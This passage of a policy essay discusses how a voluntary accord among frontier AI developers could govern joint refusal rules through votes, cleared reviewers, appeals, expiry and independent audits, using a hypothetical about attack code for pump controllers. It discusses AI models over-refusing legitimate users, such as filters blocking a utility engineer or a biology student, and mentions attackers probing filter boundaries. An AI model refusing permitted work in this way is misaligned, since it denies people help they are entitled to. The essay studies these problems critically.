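A White House task force has since added dates to the pledges. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and one of the vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who distrusts the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. In October the task force told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six signatories, which agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce plans for their technical controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges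 remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Under this schedule, each company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The company could then choose standards it already meets and an audit scope that leaves out its worst problems.

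In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, doubts the whole approach. Duball quotes him as saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Bill Gates had also said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

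A voluntary accord has some force. Public deadlines make it embarrassing to do nothing, and a company that falsely advertised an independent audit could face legal action for deceiving its customers. But none of the four layers measures over-refusal, so a developer whose model refused every question about pump software could pass them all.

### Votes and published reasons

Neither the accord nor the reports about the Authority specify how companies would adopt or remove a joint restriction. The voting rule matters most at the start. If the Authority gave six developers one vote each and users three votes in total, the developers could still pass anything by six votes to three. Seats for users protect them only if the developers can't outvote them, for example because a restriction needs separate majorities of the developers and of everyone else. FINRA has a milder version of this protection,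 since its board must have more public members than industry members.

It isn't clear who should fill the other seats. A large security company that already has vetted access might vote to refuse the engineer, because the utility would then have to hire the company. Small operators would need seats. So would people an attack would harm, such as the utility's customers, because a panel of chatbot users would probably be too permissive. Outside members also need time to learn the technical details, and their veto could be dangerous while a serious jailbreak is spreading. Developers could reasonably keep the power to adopt an emergency restriction on their own, provided the restriction ended within weeks.

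Publishing the reasons for a restriction would let the engineer see what it covers and object if a company stretched it. If the companies had justified a rule by citing attacks on pumps, they could not easily use it to refuse to discuss pump maintenance. But publishing the reasons would also inform attackers. If the Authority announces that models can now write attacks on pump controllers, some people will try to use them for that.

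The Authority could reduce this risk by withholding prompts and attack methods. It could still publish the votes, the expected benefit, the rate of mistaken refusals, and a list of categories like the one Anthropic released for Claude Fable 5. If simply revealing that an ability exists would be dangerous, the Authority could delay publication for a fixed period while software makers repair the flaw.

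### Checking secret evidence

Someone outside the companies still has to examine what they withhold. The Authority could appoint a few reviewers with security clearance and let them run the tests themselves. A company's summary would not be enough, since the company chooses what goes into it. CAISI, a public body, did this kind of work in June when it verified the new filter Anthropic had built for Fable 5.

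British courts use a comparable arrangement in some national security cases. A cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the person who may not see it. But once the advocate has seen the evidence, the two generally can't discuss the case without permission. Reviewers of AI restrictions would face the same difficulty. They might not know that a common scanning tool already finds the flaw in the utility's software, and they couldn't ask the engineer because that would mean describing the flaw. They could partly avoid this problem by asking practitioners general questions about their tools before opening the file.

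Each extra reader makes a leak more likely. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the evidence (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 5% with ten readers and about 39% with a hundred. This is a good reason to keep the panel small, but not to do without one. A small panel can become too friendly with the companies, so its members should serve fixed terms and neither work for a developer nor depend on one for grants.

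### Appeals by users and developers

An appeal lets someone correct a mistake that the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee. The biology student could show that a filter had treated a question about dying cells as weapons work, and the developer could fix the filter for everyone who asks similar questions.

The number of appeals is the main obstacle. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, had received more than a million appeals by the end of 2021 and published about 20 decisions. A panel for AI refusals could not review every complaint either. It could let the developer answer first, then group similar complaints and decide one test case for each group. This would do little for a user who needs an answer today, but it could help thousands of later users.

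Attackers would also appeal, and they could learn where the boundary lies by submitting slightly different requests. The panel could limit this by ruling on categories of request and not explaining which words triggered a filter. It could also require appellants to identify themselves, although this would deter some honest users.

Developers need a separate appeal for when the body denies them membership, fails their model or refuses to certify their auditor. A firm that FINRA turns away can appeal to the same committee that hears disciplinary cases, and then to the SEC. AI developers need a deadline for the decision almost as much as they need the right to appeal. A model may be obsolete by the time its developer wins a six-month appeal, so a competitor on the deciding committee could harm the developer just by delaying the decision. A 30-day limit would prevent that, at the risk of hasty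 decisions about difficult technical evidence.

### Expiry and freedom to depart

A restriction on attack code may make sense only until ordinary tools can write the same code. If the restriction expires after a year, its supporters have to show that it still helps. Without an expiry date, the people it burdens have to persuade the companies to remove it.

Expiry can also remove a good rule by accident. The American protections for sharing cyber threat information, for example, could lapse if Congress misses its December deadline. There is also a risk that a committee will renew every rule out of habit, with little review. The body could require new test results for each renewal and set the renewal period by how fast the danger changes. A ban on instructions for nerve agents could last five years, while a rule about software flaws might need review every six or twelve months.

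Developers could also be allowed to depart from a joint rule. Companies listed in London have long followed their corporate governance code on a "comply or explain" basis, which lets a company reject a provision if it tells its shareholders why. If one developer departs, users refused by the others can still turn to it, and everyone can see whether its users cause more harm. Allowing departures also makes a joint rule look less like an agreement not to compete, though it would not settle the antitrust question.

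The drawback is that attackers can also switch to the permissive developer, and a public notice of departure could even help them find it. This risk seems acceptable for most dual-use requests, given the open-weight models already available, but not for help with a pandemic virus. If a danger is so grave that no developer should be allowed to depart from the rule, elected legislators should impose the rule, because a law would also bind developers outside the group.

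### Who audits, and who pays

The accord lets each company choose its auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could accept a narrow scope, or assess controls it had helped design, and still satisfy the accord. Desai's firm sells such assessments and could gain business from stricter rules on qualifications, but the accord does omit these definitions.

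Financial auditing shows what can go wrong. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence about payment, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. The share of factories that auditors falsely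 reported as compliant fell by 80%, and these factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their revenue, and a public agency could assign the auditors. This would also spread the cost of assessments, which Desai warns could shut out smaller developers. But few people can test a frontier model well, and random assignment would sometimes choose the wrong specialist or give one company's secrets to a team that had just worked for its competitor. Choosing randomly from a short list of qualified teams, with a waiting period between clients, would reduce both problems.

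Even properly paid auditors need to know what to measure. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that requirements such as third-party audits rest on unstated prerequisites. One prerequisite for auditing a refusal rule is an agreed set of legitimate questions. To be 95% sure that a filter blocks fewer than 1% of these questions, an auditor needs to test about 300 and find none blocked, because a filter that blocked 1% would let all 300 through only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

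### One restriction from proposal to expiry

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can write reliable attacks on pump controllers, and proposes that all six members refuse every question from unvetted users about flaws in industrial software. The figures and dates that follow are invented.

The developers adopt an emergency rule the same day. It covers only working attack code and ends after 60 days. Three cleared reviewers spend two weeks repeating the tests. They confirm that no other available tool can produce such attacks, but find that people can already detect the flaws with ordinary scanners and get explanations of them from several open-weight models. In their public summary, they therefore support refusing to write the attack code but not refusing to explain the flaws.

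A narrower draft goes out for four weeks of comment. Several small utilities reply that managers won't replace software without proof that a flaw is real. The next draft makes an exception for code that demonstrates a flaw without changing a pump's settings. An extortionist could try to turn the demonstration into an attack, but the reviewers judge that this would still take considerable skill. On day 49 the developers approve the rule for one year by four votes to two, and the other members approve it by five to one.

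One of the developers that voted against the rule gives notice that it will depart from it. It will write full attack code for any employee whom a water industry association vouches for, which is easier for a small utility than the vetting that large companies go through. The engineer, who uses a different chatbot, asks for the permitted demonstration and gets a refusal. That chatbot's developer rejects the engineer's complaint within a week. Two weeks later, the panel rules that the chatbot's filter is stricter than the rule, and the developer has to correct the filter.

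After six months, an auditor asks each member's model 300 legitimate questions. One model blocks 27 of them, or 9%, so its true rate is probably between about 6% and 13%. The auditor publishes the rate, and customers can compare it with the other five members' rates. By the end of the year, common security tools can produce the same attack code. Nobody can show that the restriction still holds attackers back, so it expires.

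| Step | Time | Cost in secrecy | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rule | Same day, for at most 60 days | Almost none | Attackers exploit the delay |
| Cleared review | 2 weeks | Three more people see the evidence | A company exaggerates the danger or restricts too much |
| Comment and separate votes | 5 weeks | The public learns the category of danger | Developers overlook or outvote the people affected |
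| Published reasons | Same day as the vote | Attackers learn the rule's general boundary | Companies quietly widen the rule |
| Notice of departure | 2 weeks | Attackers learn which developer differs | Every provider makes the same mistake |
| Appeal | About 3 weeks | The panel sees the user's request and some of the filter's workings | A filter goes beyond the rule |
| Audit | 1 month, after six months of use | Auditors get access to each model | Companies ignore the rule or over-refuse |
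| Expiry | Review begins a month before the year ends | Fresh test results go to the reviewers | An obsolete rule survives |

The permanent rule takes seven weeks, whereas six companies could agree on one in a phone call. Attackers gain little from the delay because the emergency rule already covers the attack code. The delay does more harm to the engineer, who can't get even the demonstration during those seven weeks. If the companies kept renewing the emergency rule, the engineer might never get a proper decision, so the procedure should forbid renewal without new evidence.

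The companies could set up nearly all of this by contract, without waiting for Congress. A contract could require them to obey the appeal panel and let the panel sue a company that refused. But if the companies could amend the contract without outside consent, they could abolish the panel after it ruled against them. FINRA can't abolish its appeals process this way, because it would need the SEC's approval and federal law requires a fair procedure. An AI body without a public supervisor would at least need to give its outside members a veto over changes to their own powers.
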